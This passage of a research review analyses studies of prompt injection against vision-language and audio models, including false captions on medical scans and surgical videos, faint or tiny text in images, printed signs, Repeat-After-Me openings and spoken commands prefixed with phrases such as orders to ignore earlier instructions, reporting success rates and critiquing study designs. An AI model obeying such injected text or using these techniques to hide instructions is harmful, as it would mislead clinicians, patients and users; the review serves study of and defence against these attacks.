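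With 18 patients, one unusual picture can shift a miss rate by more than five points. Asking about each picture three times shows how much a model's replies vary but doesn't add patients. Clusmann and colleagues averaged the three replies before running their statistical tests, so the tests don't overstate the sample size. The increases for GPT-4o and Reka Core are far too large to be due to chance.

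Differences between kinds of image are harder to interpret. The average attack success rate was 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy, 58% for CT and 61% for tissue slides. A low rate can mean that a model resisted the instruction or that it couldn't detect the lesion. In the preprint, Claude 3 Opus missed the lesion in every ultrasound reply without an injection, and its attack success rate for ultrasound was −15%. In some replies without an injection, it also described two patients' liver scans as scans of the brain.

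### Why the routes aren't directly comparable

In the journal article, typed text and writing in the target picture both caused misses in almost all trials, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Writing in the previous picture did less harm. The article gives these comparisons in words and a chart, but the preprint has exact miss rates for its nine liver scans:

| Model (preprint figures) | No injection | Typed text | Target picture | Previous picture |
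|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 100% | 78% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 78% | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 100% | 96% | 70% |
| Reka Core | 26% | 85% | 93% | 0% |

The typed instruction seems to have been the whole prompt, which would have given it an advantage unrelated to its route. It would also mean that the experiment didn't test different positions within the text. Without an attack, the models received a request to describe the image and a template with a line for pathologies. The preprint lists the typed injection as a separate prompt without that request or template, and Reka Core's published replies to it are ordinary prose with none of the template's headings.

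This also changes how to interpret a successful attack. A model that received only the typed instruction had no other request to follow, and its apparent user wanted it to call the organ healthy. An instruction written in the target picture conflicted with a typed request about pathologies, so it is the better test of injection. GPT-4o still missed 96% of the lesions when the instruction was in the picture.

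The instruction in the previous picture was worded differently. It told the model to describe that picture accurately, then ignore the pathology in the next one and keep the instructions secret. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that this route was weaker because a model's safeguards can catch an instruction more easily once the model has written it out. The different wording could also explain the weaker effect, as could the extra distance between the instruction and the answer.

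Claude 3 Opus and Reka Core missed fewer lesions when the instruction was in the previous picture than when there was no injection. Perhaps the mention of pathology prompted them to look for lesions. But each rate comes from at most nine patients, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### Faint and tiny lettering

Clusmann and colleagues wrote the instructions in large, clear letters, in faint, near-black letters on a black background, or in tiny letters. People would easily overlook the last two. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed lesions about equally often with all three styles. With the faint letters, the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

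These comparisons also don't separate the effect of lettering style from differences between patients. The article reports 54 combinations of patient and injection for each model, which equals 18 patients times three routes. That allows only one lettering style per patient, and the preprint's tables fit the same design, so each style appeared on a different group of about six patients. Claude 3 Opus's 14% miss rate with faint lettering is well below its 35% miss rate without any injection. A hidden instruction to call organs healthy is unlikely to have helped the model detect lesions, so the patients with faint lettering probably had lesions that were easier to see.

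A much larger experiment found that hidden text is weaker than visible text but still effective. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asked ten models whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. When a false radiology report was visible in the image, every model reported a tumour in every healthy brain, and the median attack success rate was 97%. Text that human reviewers couldn't see had a median success rate of 57%. With this hidden text, the median model reported tumours in 84% of healthy brains, compared with about 41% without an attack.

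### Newer models and a single word

The models in Clusmann and colleagues' experiment are now more than two years old. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) tested later models in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, using 18 cancer images of the same six kinds and putting instructions in the text and in the images. The attack success rate was 38% for MedGemma, 48% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% for GPT-5 and 69% for Claude 4.1 Opus. They suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant, but it was the only medical model they tested, and it showed no such advantage in the experiments with misleading X-ray notes or insistent users.

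Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, kept the wording the same across routes. In April 2026 they showed Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. The attack was one word giving the wrong diagnosis, either written in small letters in a corner of the image, placed in the file's metadata (information stored with the image but not visible in it), or both.

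All three routes cut accuracy from about 60% to between 0% and 2%. Without the added word, Claude was right on 33 images and the other two models on 30 each, counting the majority of three replies for each image. Adding the word by any of the routes overturned all of those correct answers. The web interfaces must have passed the metadata to the models in some form, but Güler and colleagues didn't trace how.

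They call this a worst case because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to give the opposite one. An attacker would need that knowledge to make every answer wrong, but could hide cancers just by labelling every picture "benign". The experiment did test this one fixed word, because all 26 melanoma images carried it. Without the word, Claude had found 16 of the melanomas, GPT-5.4 10 and Gemini 4. With it, none of those 30 answers stayed correct.

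The models were already poor at this task, where guessing would have been right half the time, so the result doesn't show that one word would override a picture the model can read well.

Repeating the question would not have exposed the attack, because the models would usually have given the same wrong answer each time. With the false word, their answers varied across the three attempts for at most 2% of images, compared with 15% to 25% without it. Their stated confidence stayed about the same or rose when the false word was present.

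### False claims about surgical video

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, published in July, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) moved from still images to video, where the timing and duration of an injection can also vary. They collected 100 clips, most 30 seconds long, and asked questions from eight tasks. Some asked whether a sponge, needle, specimen bag, polyp or bleeding was visible. Others asked for the stage of an operation, the surgeon's skill, or whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy well enough to remove a gallbladder safely. Each task had ten clips, except the last, which had 30.

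The researchers chose clips with clear answers, and without an attack the models answered 65% to 80% of them correctly. Five tasks asked whether something was visible, and the correct answer was always yes. A model that tended to answer yes would therefore have done well on those tasks, and the only possible error was a false denial.

The typed attack was a false statement about the clip, such as a claim that no sponge was present. It didn't order the model to do anything. Both its wording and its position depended on the task:

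| Position of the false statement | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Beginning of the prompt | Polyps, surgical skill |
| Middle of the prompt | Sponges, needles, specimen bags, stage of the operation, safe view of the anatomy |
| End of the prompt | Bleeding |

As in VLA-Fool, the wording changed along with the position, so these results can't show whether position mattered. The methods also give two contradictory statements for the polyp task. The one in the table of prompts is that there is no polyp, but the one quoted in the description of the procedure is that polyps are clearly visible. The second would have been true, so it is probably a slip.

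For the visual attack, they added a caption to the top-right corner of the video that looked like the output of an automatic detection system. It appeared in the first frame only, the last frame only, the first half of the clip, or throughout. Mean accuracy across all tasks was:

| Model | No attack | Typed text | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
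| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

A caption that stayed on screen throughout did about as much damage as the typed statement. Their effects differed by at most five points for any model, and the typed text was stronger for two models and the caption for the other two. A false claim can apparently have its full effect outside the text prompt, although the caption's official look may have compensated for on-screen text being a weaker route.

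Zhang and colleagues date all their experiments to February 2026, though the models they tested are older. The date is puzzling for Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists September 2025 as the retirement date for that model's last stable version. Either the dates or the model's name may be wrong. The figures for Qwen leave out the 7% of its outputs that were censored.

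### Early and late captions

Models differed in whether an early or a late caption reduced accuracy more. Qwen scored 39% with the caption in the first frame and 59% with it in the last, so the early caption did more harm. The late caption did more harm to o4-mini-high, which scored 44% with the caption in the first frame and 39% with it in the last. The early caption was slightly more harmful for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as was the late caption for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

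Only Qwen's difference is large enough to take seriously. The other three differences are between two and five points, where each point is one clip out of 100. Zhang and colleagues tested each condition against the results without an attack, but they don't report a test between the early and late conditions.

They suggest that Qwen may give more weight to early frames, but the way the software samples the video could also be responsible. A 30-second clip at 25 frames per second has 750 frames, and VLMs usually process only a selection of them. If the selection always includes the first frame but often skips the last, a late caption will sometimes never reach the model. That would also explain how a caption lasting a twenty-fifth of a second could lower Qwen's score by 31 points, since one frame is a much larger share of a small selection. The team reports only that it used default settings,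 so readers can't check this.

The questions about sponges, needles and specimen bags all asked what was present at the end of the clip, so a caption in the last frame appeared at the moment they asked about. On these tasks, o4-mini-high was especially sensitive to late captions, so its small overall difference between caption positions may come from the questions and not from a general preference for recent frames.

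The effect of duration is clearer. Three of the captions started in the first frame and differed only in how long they lasted, and accuracy fell with each extension for every model. Most of the loss came before the caption covered the whole clip. Extending it from one frame to half the clip lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 32 points, and extending it to the full clip lowered it by another seven. However, the last extension also changed the timing, because only the full-length caption was still visible at the end. Testing a caption over the second half alone would have separated the two effects.

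### False alarms and disguised captions

Zhang and colleagues then looked more closely at bleeding, using ten clips that showed it and ten that didn't. Each clip had a full-length caption claiming the opposite of what the clip showed. This test could produce false reports of bleeding as well as false denials, while the main experiment could produce only false denials.

| Model | Bleeding, no caption | Bleeding, caption denies it | No bleeding, no caption | No bleeding, caption reports it |
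|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

The figures again show accuracy. The captions caused false alarms at least as easily as missed bleeding, so a tendency to answer no doesn't fully explain their effect. They were the same for all ten clips of each kind, which makes them universal across those clips. The models identified nearly all the bleeding without a caption, so most of the errors in the second column are cases where the caption overrode an image they could read correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model in the main experiment, still answered correctly on about three-quarters of the bleeding clips despite the caption.

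The team also disguised the false denial as either a readout from surgical equipment or red text a fifth of the normal size. The readout was as effective as the ordinary caption against o4-mini-high, which scored 50% with either. Both disguises were less effective against Qwen, which scored 42% with the ordinary caption, 58% with the readout and 88% with the small red text.

The disguised captions mostly failed against both Gemini models, which scored between 83% and 93%. Zhang and colleagues say that these captions caused clinically relevant declines in all models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the equipment readout changed only about two of 30 replies, and the 30 replies came from ten clips. The evidence that the disguises work is much stronger for the other two models.

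### What the written reasoning can show

In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step about the ten bleeding clips. Each model had to assess the fluid's colour, source and amount, and whether it was flowing, before deciding whether there was bleeding. The prompt included worked examples.

Without a caption, both Gemini models got every step right and Qwen got 97% right. The false caption caused errors in both the steps and the verdict. With it, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 70% and 87% on the four steps and 70% on the verdict. o4-mini-high's scores fell from 73% to 37% on flow and the verdict, and from 73% to 33% on quantity. Colour scores were relatively unaffected across the models.

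Zhang and colleagues conclude that the captions disrupt perception and don't merely override the final decision. Their evidence is that the mistakes appear in the descriptions before they appear in the verdict. But a model may not reach its conclusions in the order it writes them. The caption was in the input from the start, so the model could have encoded the blood correctly, based its verdict on the caption's claim of no bleeding, and written descriptions to match.

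The pattern of errors fits that explanation too. A claim that there is no bleeding contradicts a report of flowing blood or a large amount of it, but not a report that something is red, because the inside of a body is red anyway. A model that was fitting its description to the caption would therefore change flow and quantity more than colour, as these models did. Zhang and colleagues think the captions affect moving features more than static ones, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

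It also doesn't show clearly whether reasoning helps a model resist. Under the false caption, the step-by-step prompt raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 57% to 70%. It left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 77% and lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The 13-point changes for Gemini 1.5 Pro and o4-mini-high each amount to about four replies out of 30. Qwen improved more, but the worked examples may have helped it as much as the reasoning did, since they showed how to look for signs of bleeding.

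Güler and colleagues' results suggest that the false word mainly affects the diagnosis rather than damaging perception in general. Their models also had to estimate things such as the mole's size and its place on the body. The false word cut diagnostic accuracy by about 60 points but lowered average accuracy on seven other items by less than two. Only the size estimates got measurably worse, from 61% to 53%. This is limited evidence, because several items, such as family history, can't be read from a picture.

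A better test of perception would show the models the same clips with the false caption, each in a separate conversation, and ask only whether any fluid is moving instead of asking about bleeding. If the models still described the flow correctly, the caption would have changed what they concluded about the blood without preventing them from seeing it. If they failed, a researcher would still need to examine the models' internal vectors, because a caption about bleeding could also bias an answer about moving fluid.

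## Phrases written into the image or spoken in the audio

An attacker who controls only a picture or a recording can put the injection phrase there, as researchers did with the captions on medical scans and surgical videos. The phrase's position is then its place in the picture or its timing in the recording, rather than its place in the prompt text. The model must also be able to make out the words, so small letters, low contrast or background noise can block a phrase that would work if typed. When such an attack fails, the model may have recognized the phrase but not followed it, or may not have recognized it at all.

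### Reading a phrase and following it

*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) tested separately whether models could read text in an image and whether they would obey it. A photograph of a tiger carried an instruction in large text to give a greeting instead of describing the picture. Every model could report what was written, including PaliGemma, which has only 3 billion parameters, but only LLaVA-NeXT-72B, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o obeyed. When the instruction was to answer as if the picture showed a cat, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied.

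One photograph is weak evidence, but an earlier study of GPT-4V, *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024), also concluded that the attack works only if the model is good at both recognising characters and following instructions. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack.

Zhu then asked LLaVA-NeXT-72B to name the breed in 500 photographs of cats and dogs, giving it four options for each. Without an attack, the model got 91% right. The injection was a fixed instruction with one blank, filled with a wrong breed from the four options. Zhu wrote it faintly where the background colour was most even and limited how far any colour value could change on a scale of 255.

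| Largest colour change | Copies of the phrase | Any wrong answer | The wrong breed that the phrase named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 30.4% | 26.6% |
| 8 | 4 | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| 16 | 1 | 51.0% | 48.6% |
| 16 | 4 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 32 | 1 | 70.4% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 4 | 77.0% | 76.6% |

These figures slightly overstate how well the attack works, because each is the best result from five font sizes. They are still some of the clearest evidence that text in an image can override what the image shows. Without the text, the model was wrong on only 9% of the photographs, so in the last row the phrase overrode at least 68% of them. Nearly all the wrong answers were the one the attacker wanted.

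Readable words seem to deliver a message far more reliably than noise does. Liu and Lao's universal noise almost never produced the attacker's exact message, although it could change colour values as much as the text in the middle rows. The comparison is uneven, because picking one of four listed breeds is much easier than reproducing a web address, and Liu and Lao's models were much smaller. But when Zhu optimised noise on a smaller model and added it to the same photographs, it produced the chosen breed at most 12.6% of the time.

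### With and without a competing task

In the 2024 study, text in the image made GPT-4V drop the user's task for the attacker's in 15.8% of trials. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, report much higher rates for GPT-4-turbo, a related model. They wrote 12 fixed phrases in neon purple across the centre of everyday photographs. Each phrase was an instruction to output a meaningless string instead of describing the picture. Success rates ranged from 73% to 100% and averaged 90%. Two phrases reached 100%, one of which repeats the same instruction several times. The paper prints only that phrase in full, so readers can't tell why the weakest ones succeeded less often.

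The two results aren't comparable. In the 2024 study, the model had to abandon the user's task to follow the written order. Nagaraja and colleagues sent the photograph without a question, so the written order was the model's only instruction. The phrases, pictures and models also differed. Neither figure measures how often a phrase overrides what an image shows, because a model that outputs a meaningless string hasn't contradicted anything in the photograph.

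In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested attacks against a real user request. They took 100 scanned documents, each with a question about its contents, and added one line of text at the top of the page. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to call a software tool, such as one that pays a bill. The attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right details.

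Most injections tell the model to abandon the user's task. The Repeat-After-Me phrase instead specifies how the reply should begin. A model can comply and still answer the user's question afterwards, so the phrase has less to overcome. Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary written instruction with a fixed phrase of this kind, then added wordings that had worked before, and finally let a language model rewrite the phrase up to 1,600 times for each document:

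| Version of the attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Fixed phrase giving the start of the reply | 4% | 6% | 32% |
| With wordings that worked before | 6% | 6% | 75% |
| With rewriting for each document | 47% | 47% | 85% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last row, but the fixed phrase is the closest to a universal injection phrase. An attacker can write it without knowing the document or the question, and only has to specify the tool call they want. It rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Across all six models in the experiment, including three open ones, it raised the average success rate from 8.7% to 31.7%.

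A refined phrase is more dangerous. Refined phrases moved to a different document with a different question succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about two-thirds of their original rates. Phrases refined on Claude Opus 4.7 worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. These phrases are therefore partly universal across documents and questions, and less so across models.

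In a second test, the attacker tried to obtain private information that the developer had instructed the model not to reveal. With rewriting, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on the other two commercial models. Neither test measures whether injected text can override what a document shows, because the injected text made no claim about the document's contents.

### Typed text and written images compared

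Evidence conflicts on whether phrases work less well when written in an image than when typed. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compares the two using 1,000 harmful requests, so it tests whether models break their safety rules rather than whether they misread an image. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed requests and 8% of those written in images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 47% and 22%. Qwen3-VL-4B and Mistral Large 3 each complied about equally often with both.

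Chen and colleagues simulated an agent that reads messages in a public chat channel, with warnings around any text from strangers. Typed injections alone succeeded 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5. Adding an injected picture raised the success rate to 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% on GPT-5.5.

The warnings that protected the agent from typed text may not have worked against the picture. But the attacks also differed in wording. The typed ones started from fake conversations, while the pictures used the Repeat-After-Me method, so the comparison can't show how much the picture itself contributed.

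### Size and contrast

Nagaraja and colleagues shrank the eight phrases that had worked at least 90% of the time. At 30% of the original font scale, average success was 38%. It fell to 10% at a scale of 20% and to zero at a scale of 10%. At 30%, which they describe as the threshold for a reliable attack, the phrases still failed too often to be reliable. Success presumably keeps rising above that size.

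They also tried to hide the text by giving it nearly the same colour as the background. Matching each letter to the patch behind it gave at most 25% success, and blending each pixel separately gave at most 10%. A single colour for the whole phrase, slightly brighter than the region's average, worked best. This method produced the paper's 64% figure, but only with a prefix telling the model to ignore the particular objects in the photograph, which GPT-4o had listed in advance for each picture. Without the prefix, the fixed phrase succeeded 41% of the time, which is the more appropriate figure for a universal phrase under these conditions. The paper reports no test of whether people noticed the text.

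Legibility matters more for some newer models than for others. With letters 8 pixels high, the success rate of Chen and colleagues' attack fell from 47% to 7% on Claude Opus 4.7 and to 5% on GPT-5.5, but it was still 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the text had almost no contrast with the page, the attack never worked on the first two models but worked 77% of the time on Gemini. A person could easily miss such text, so Gemini is the easiest of the three to attack covertly because it reads faint writing best.

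In *Reading Between the Pixels*, however, injections succeeded most often with medium-sized letters, not with the largest, which were 28 pixels high. Letters 6 pixels high almost never worked.

### Place in the picture

Chen and colleagues moved their text around the page and measured how often the tool-call attack succeeded:

| Place of the text | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
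| Top | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| Right | 7% | 6% | 45% |

Phrases at the top of the page worked best on all three models, by a wide margin. VLMs usually pass image patches to the language model row by row, so the top of the page is furthest from the answer. If phrases worked better the closer they were to the answer, the top should have been the weakest of these positions. The advantage of late placement found in typed text therefore doesn't seem to carry over to writing inside an image, although nobody outside the companies knows exactly how these models order their visual tokens.

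The comparison may unfairly favour the top of the page, because the researchers refined their phrases with the text there and don't say that they did the same for the other positions. Text in the centre may also have covered part of the document, and text at the sides may have needed a different layout. The comparison doesn't include the bottom of the page, which would have been the most informative contrast.

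Nagaraja and colleagues found injected text most effective at the top right and bottom middle of photographs, but they give no figures. They favoured those regions and large, evenly coloured ones when placing text in their attack, so legibility may partly explain the result.

### Signs in a real scene

A phrase can also appear on a physical object in front of the camera. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put printed instructions on objects such as paper bags and posters. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the same sign has to work for any question. The researchers generated 100 candidate phrases and kept the one that another model could read most reliably.

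Each phrase addressed the model by name, because an informal test with four models had suggested that the name affects whether a model follows an order. All four followed an order on a sign when it was addressed to them by name, two did when it had no name, and none did when it was addressed to a different name. Each phrase is therefore universal across questions and scenes, but only for systems with that name.

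Ling and colleagues tested their signs on ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, in simulated streets and buildings. The signs succeeded more than 70% of the time in most combinations of model and task, though their success rate against Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 35%. The researchers then mounted a camera on a small vehicle and asked six models for navigation decisions, and the signs succeeded 80% to 98% of the time.

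Those rates may be too high. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the word that the sign demanded. The researchers give "stop" as an example of such a word, but it was also one of the six actions that the vehicle's model could choose. The tables don't include a rate without a sign, so readers can't subtract the times when the model would have chosen "stop" anyway.

The attack weakened with distance and angle more than the paper's description of it as robust suggests. Moving the sign from one metre to five cut success on GPT-4o from 93% to 36%. When the sign was viewed from 60 degrees to the side, success rates were between 3% and 31% across all models. People could still read the text at that angle, though less easily, so the drop was partly due to the models' reading ability. Language also mattered for GPT-4-turbo, which followed signs in English 98% of the time but signs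 in Chinese, French or Spanish only 19% to 24% of the time. GPT-4o followed signs in each of the four languages at least 87% of the time.

The researchers chose where to put the sign by using CLIP, an open vision model, to predict which parts of the scene would get the most attention. In one scene they put the same sign in three places, and the success rate rose from 70% to 82% to 87% as predicted attention increased. The difference is modest and comes from a single scene, and the sign may also have been easier to read in some places than in others.

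### Fixed openings in spoken commands

Spoken injections are usually heard alongside someone else's voice. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept audio by playing a malicious command over a user's ordinary request. For example, a user might ask the assistant to pay the water bill while another voice asks it to approve all transfers. The researchers disguised the second voice in ten ways, such as making it whisper, speeding it up or moving it to frequencies that people can't hear.

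Each command came after one of six fixed openings. Attacks succeeded most often, 60.8% of the time, when the opening said the previous task was finished, and least often, 19.7% of the time, when it imitated the end of the model's own reasoning. The other four openings imitated a system alert, told the model to ignore earlier instructions, announced an updated task, or acknowledged the request and moved on to the next.

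The 41-point gap between best and worst suggests that the wording of a short, reusable opening matters a lot. But Liu and colleagues don't say whether they paired every opening with the same commands, so some openings may have had easier commands. They also report no results without an opening, so it's unclear whether the weakest ones helped at all.

How well the model could recognize the spoken command mattered even more. Averaged over all models, success ranged from 5.8% for whispered commands to 81.6% for one of the inaudible methods. Differences in how well models recognize speech also affect comparisons between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed only 27% of the injected commands, but it carried out only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack. Gemini 3 Pro followed 69% of the injected commands and carried out 93% of users' requests when there was no attack.

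Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro still completed the user's request 41% of the time. That figure and the 69% add up to 110%, so in at least a tenth of the trials the model must have carried out both the attacker's command and the user's request.

The researchers measured only how much of the user's speech the command covered, so the experiment doesn't show whether a command works better early or late in a recording. As the overlap grew, attack success stayed level or rose, while the share of user requests completed fell, often to below 20% when the overlap exceeded three-quarters.

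### Captions in front of a multimodal judge

Some developers use VLMs to score pictures, for instance on how well an image matches the description used to generate it. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested whether writing that description across the image would raise its score. They used 750 generated images, two open models and six scoring methods.

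The caption raised the average score substantially in only one of 12 combinations of model and scoring method, where LLaVA-1.5's average rose from 63.0 to 70.9 out of 100. In the other 11, the score changed by about one point or less. Blurring the images lowered Qwen2.5-VL's scores by up to 12 points, so visual quality affected that judge far more than the caption did. No test put a caption on a blurred image to see whether it could offset the blur.

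The team also wrote harmless descriptions over 750 unsafe images to make them seem acceptable. This lowered the safety score in seven of ten combinations, the opposite of what an attacker would want.

Wang and colleagues found that the caption drew the model's attention, and they conclude that the judge relies exclusively on reading the text. Their scores contradict this, because a judge that only read the text would give nearly full marks to any image carrying its own description. The captions may have been too faint to have much effect, since they report that all the attacks stayed within a colour change of 8 out of 255.

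Optimised pixel changes worked much better than captions on the open models, and raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 63.0 to 98.6 with the same method. Changes optimised on Qwen2.5-VL raised GPT-5's scores by less than one point.

A caption only describes the image, whereas the phrases that fooled text-only judges praised the work or imitated a solution. Wang and colleagues did not try the closest visual equivalent, which would be an order, written in the image, to give full marks.

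## Explanations of why text can win over the image

A false phrase could override a picture in at least three ways. The model may add up the evidence from both, with the text supplying more of it. The extra words may shift the answer regardless of their meaning. Or the model may encode what the picture shows but still base its answer on the text. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on small open models, and each implies something different about how a fixed phrase would affect the answer.

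### Adding up the evidence

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) borrow a model from research on human perception. When two senses disagree, people usually combine them and give more weight to the more reliable one. To see whether VLMs do something similar, the team gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with a picture that supported one answer and a passage that supported another.

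They measured each model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the picture's answer. A positive value favours the text, and zero means that the two are equally likely. Their formula is

log-odds = π + β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V

Here π is the log-odds when the model is given only the question. The text evidence, e_T, is how far the passage alone moves the log-odds, and e_V is the same measure for the picture alone. Usually e_V is negative, because the picture supports the other answer. The weights β_T and β_V are the only fitted numbers, with one pair for each model and dataset. An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1 if the two sources were independent.

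To test the formula, Barua and colleagues blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages with random ones. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict the log-odds in cases where both were damaged. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that always follows the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, so the models apparently blend the two sources. The same weights worked when the researchers blacked out pixels and made the passages vaguer instead.

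A model can give the picture more weight and still follow the text. On RealworldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, these are the averages for Qwen3.5-4B with undamaged pictures and passages:

| Source | Evidence | Weight | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | | | −0.10 |
| Passage | +4.77 | 0.477 | +2.27 |
| Picture | −1.65 | 0.707 | −1.17 |
| Total | | | +1.00 |

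Log-odds of 1.00 give the text's answer a probability of about 73%. The picture has one and a half times the weight of the passage, but the passage supplies almost three times as much evidence. The passage states its answer outright, while the model has to work out the picture's answer. Barua and colleagues therefore argue that the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported results largely from the text's stronger evidence.

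Part of the gap comes from pictures that the models misread. Even without a passage, the four models favoured the picture's answer on only 69% to 80% of the RealworldQA questions. Where a model would have been wrong anyway, the text has not overridden the image. The log-odds also predict what a model writes imperfectly. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, their choices agreed with the log-odds 75% to 82% of the time, excluding cases where the choice changed with the order of the options.

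The formula gives a threshold for a fixed phrase. In the RealworldQA example, a phrase would need evidence of more than 2.66 to win against the average picture, which means that without the picture it would have to make the false answer about 14 times as likely relative to the true one. A phrase that names one answer might do this on many questions. A general order to ignore the picture supplies almost no evidence for any answer because it names none, so it could win only by changing the weights. Barua and colleagues didn't test orders, so it is unknown whether a phrase can win that way.

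### How unrelated text shifts the answer

Even text that has nothing to do with the picture can change the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked four open models yes-or-no questions about pictures and added a random sentence from Wikipedia. They compared three prompt formats:

- the image and the question;
- the image, the question and the sentence;
- the image, the question, an introduction calling the sentence a caption that was possibly related to the image, and the sentence.

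For each prompt they measured the margin, which is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". A straight line described the change fairly well:

new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

The slope a shows how much of the model's original preference remains, and b is a constant shift towards one answer. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a slope of 0.55 and a shift of −1.05 when the unrelated sentence came with the introduction. If the model was originally 80% sure that the answer is "Yes", a margin of 1.39, the sentence lowers the margin to −0.28. The probability of "Yes" falls to 43%, and the answer changes to "No". The answer stays "Yes" only if its original probability was above about 87%.

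The changes were therefore concentrated among answers the model was unsure of. LLaVA changed 42% of its answers in the group of POPE questions with the smallest margins, compared with 0.1% in the group with the largest. This could explain why neutral text barely affected GPT-4o in the experiment on persuasion after a correct answer, which used only questions that all 11 models had answered correctly.

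Wang and colleagues also moved the sentence, in a test limited to LLaVA and POPE. The image came first throughout, and the added text always included the introduction:

| Added text | Slope a | Push b | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence before the question | 0.73 | −0.04 | 3.7% |
| Sentence after the question | 0.55 | −1.05 | 16.5% |
| Introduction without a sentence, after the question | 0.58 | −0.91 | 13.5% |

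The same unrelated text changed over four times as many answers when it came after the question as when it came before. Most of the effect remained when the researchers left out the sentence and kept only the introduction. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because in the paper's main results only 2.3% of LLaVA's answers on POPE changed when the sentence followed the question. The main results may count written answers while the position test compares probabilities, but Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The effect also varies widely between models. On another benchmark, MME, 4% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers changed with the sentence alone and 42% with the introduction.

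The push towards "No" reversed when LLaVA had to answer "True" or "False" instead, and with the introduction the share of positive answers on POPE rose from 44% to 87%. The push is therefore not a general tendency to deny things. When an injection phrase seems to make a model deny what an image shows, part of the effect might come from the words allowed as answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the line comes from how attention works. Attention weights sum to 1, so new tokens take some of the weight from the image and the question. If the original tokens keep a share λ, the new margin is roughly λ times the old margin plus (1 − λ) times the new text's contribution. Here λ is the slope and the second term is the push. By this reasoning, longer text should usually lower the slope. In their own test with the text before the question, the slope rose slightly with length, from 0.70 to 0.74,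 so dilution by extra tokens can't be the whole explanation.

The straight line is compatible with adding up evidence. When Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to individual questions, every weight was below 1, so the picture counted for less when there was also a passage. A slope below 1 describes the same weakening. The match is only rough, because some weights rose above 1 when the team fitted them to averages over many questions. Wang and colleagues add the constant push, which depends on the prompt's format and not on any evidence in the text.

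### Why a neutral phrase is a necessary control

A further test on POPE shows that an experiment without neutral text can overstate the effect of a false statement. When the correct answer was yes, a false statement that the object was absent lowered LLaVA's margin by an average of 2.63, while a sentence unrelated to the picture lowered it by 1.96. About three-quarters of the false statement's apparent effect would therefore have occurred with unrelated text.

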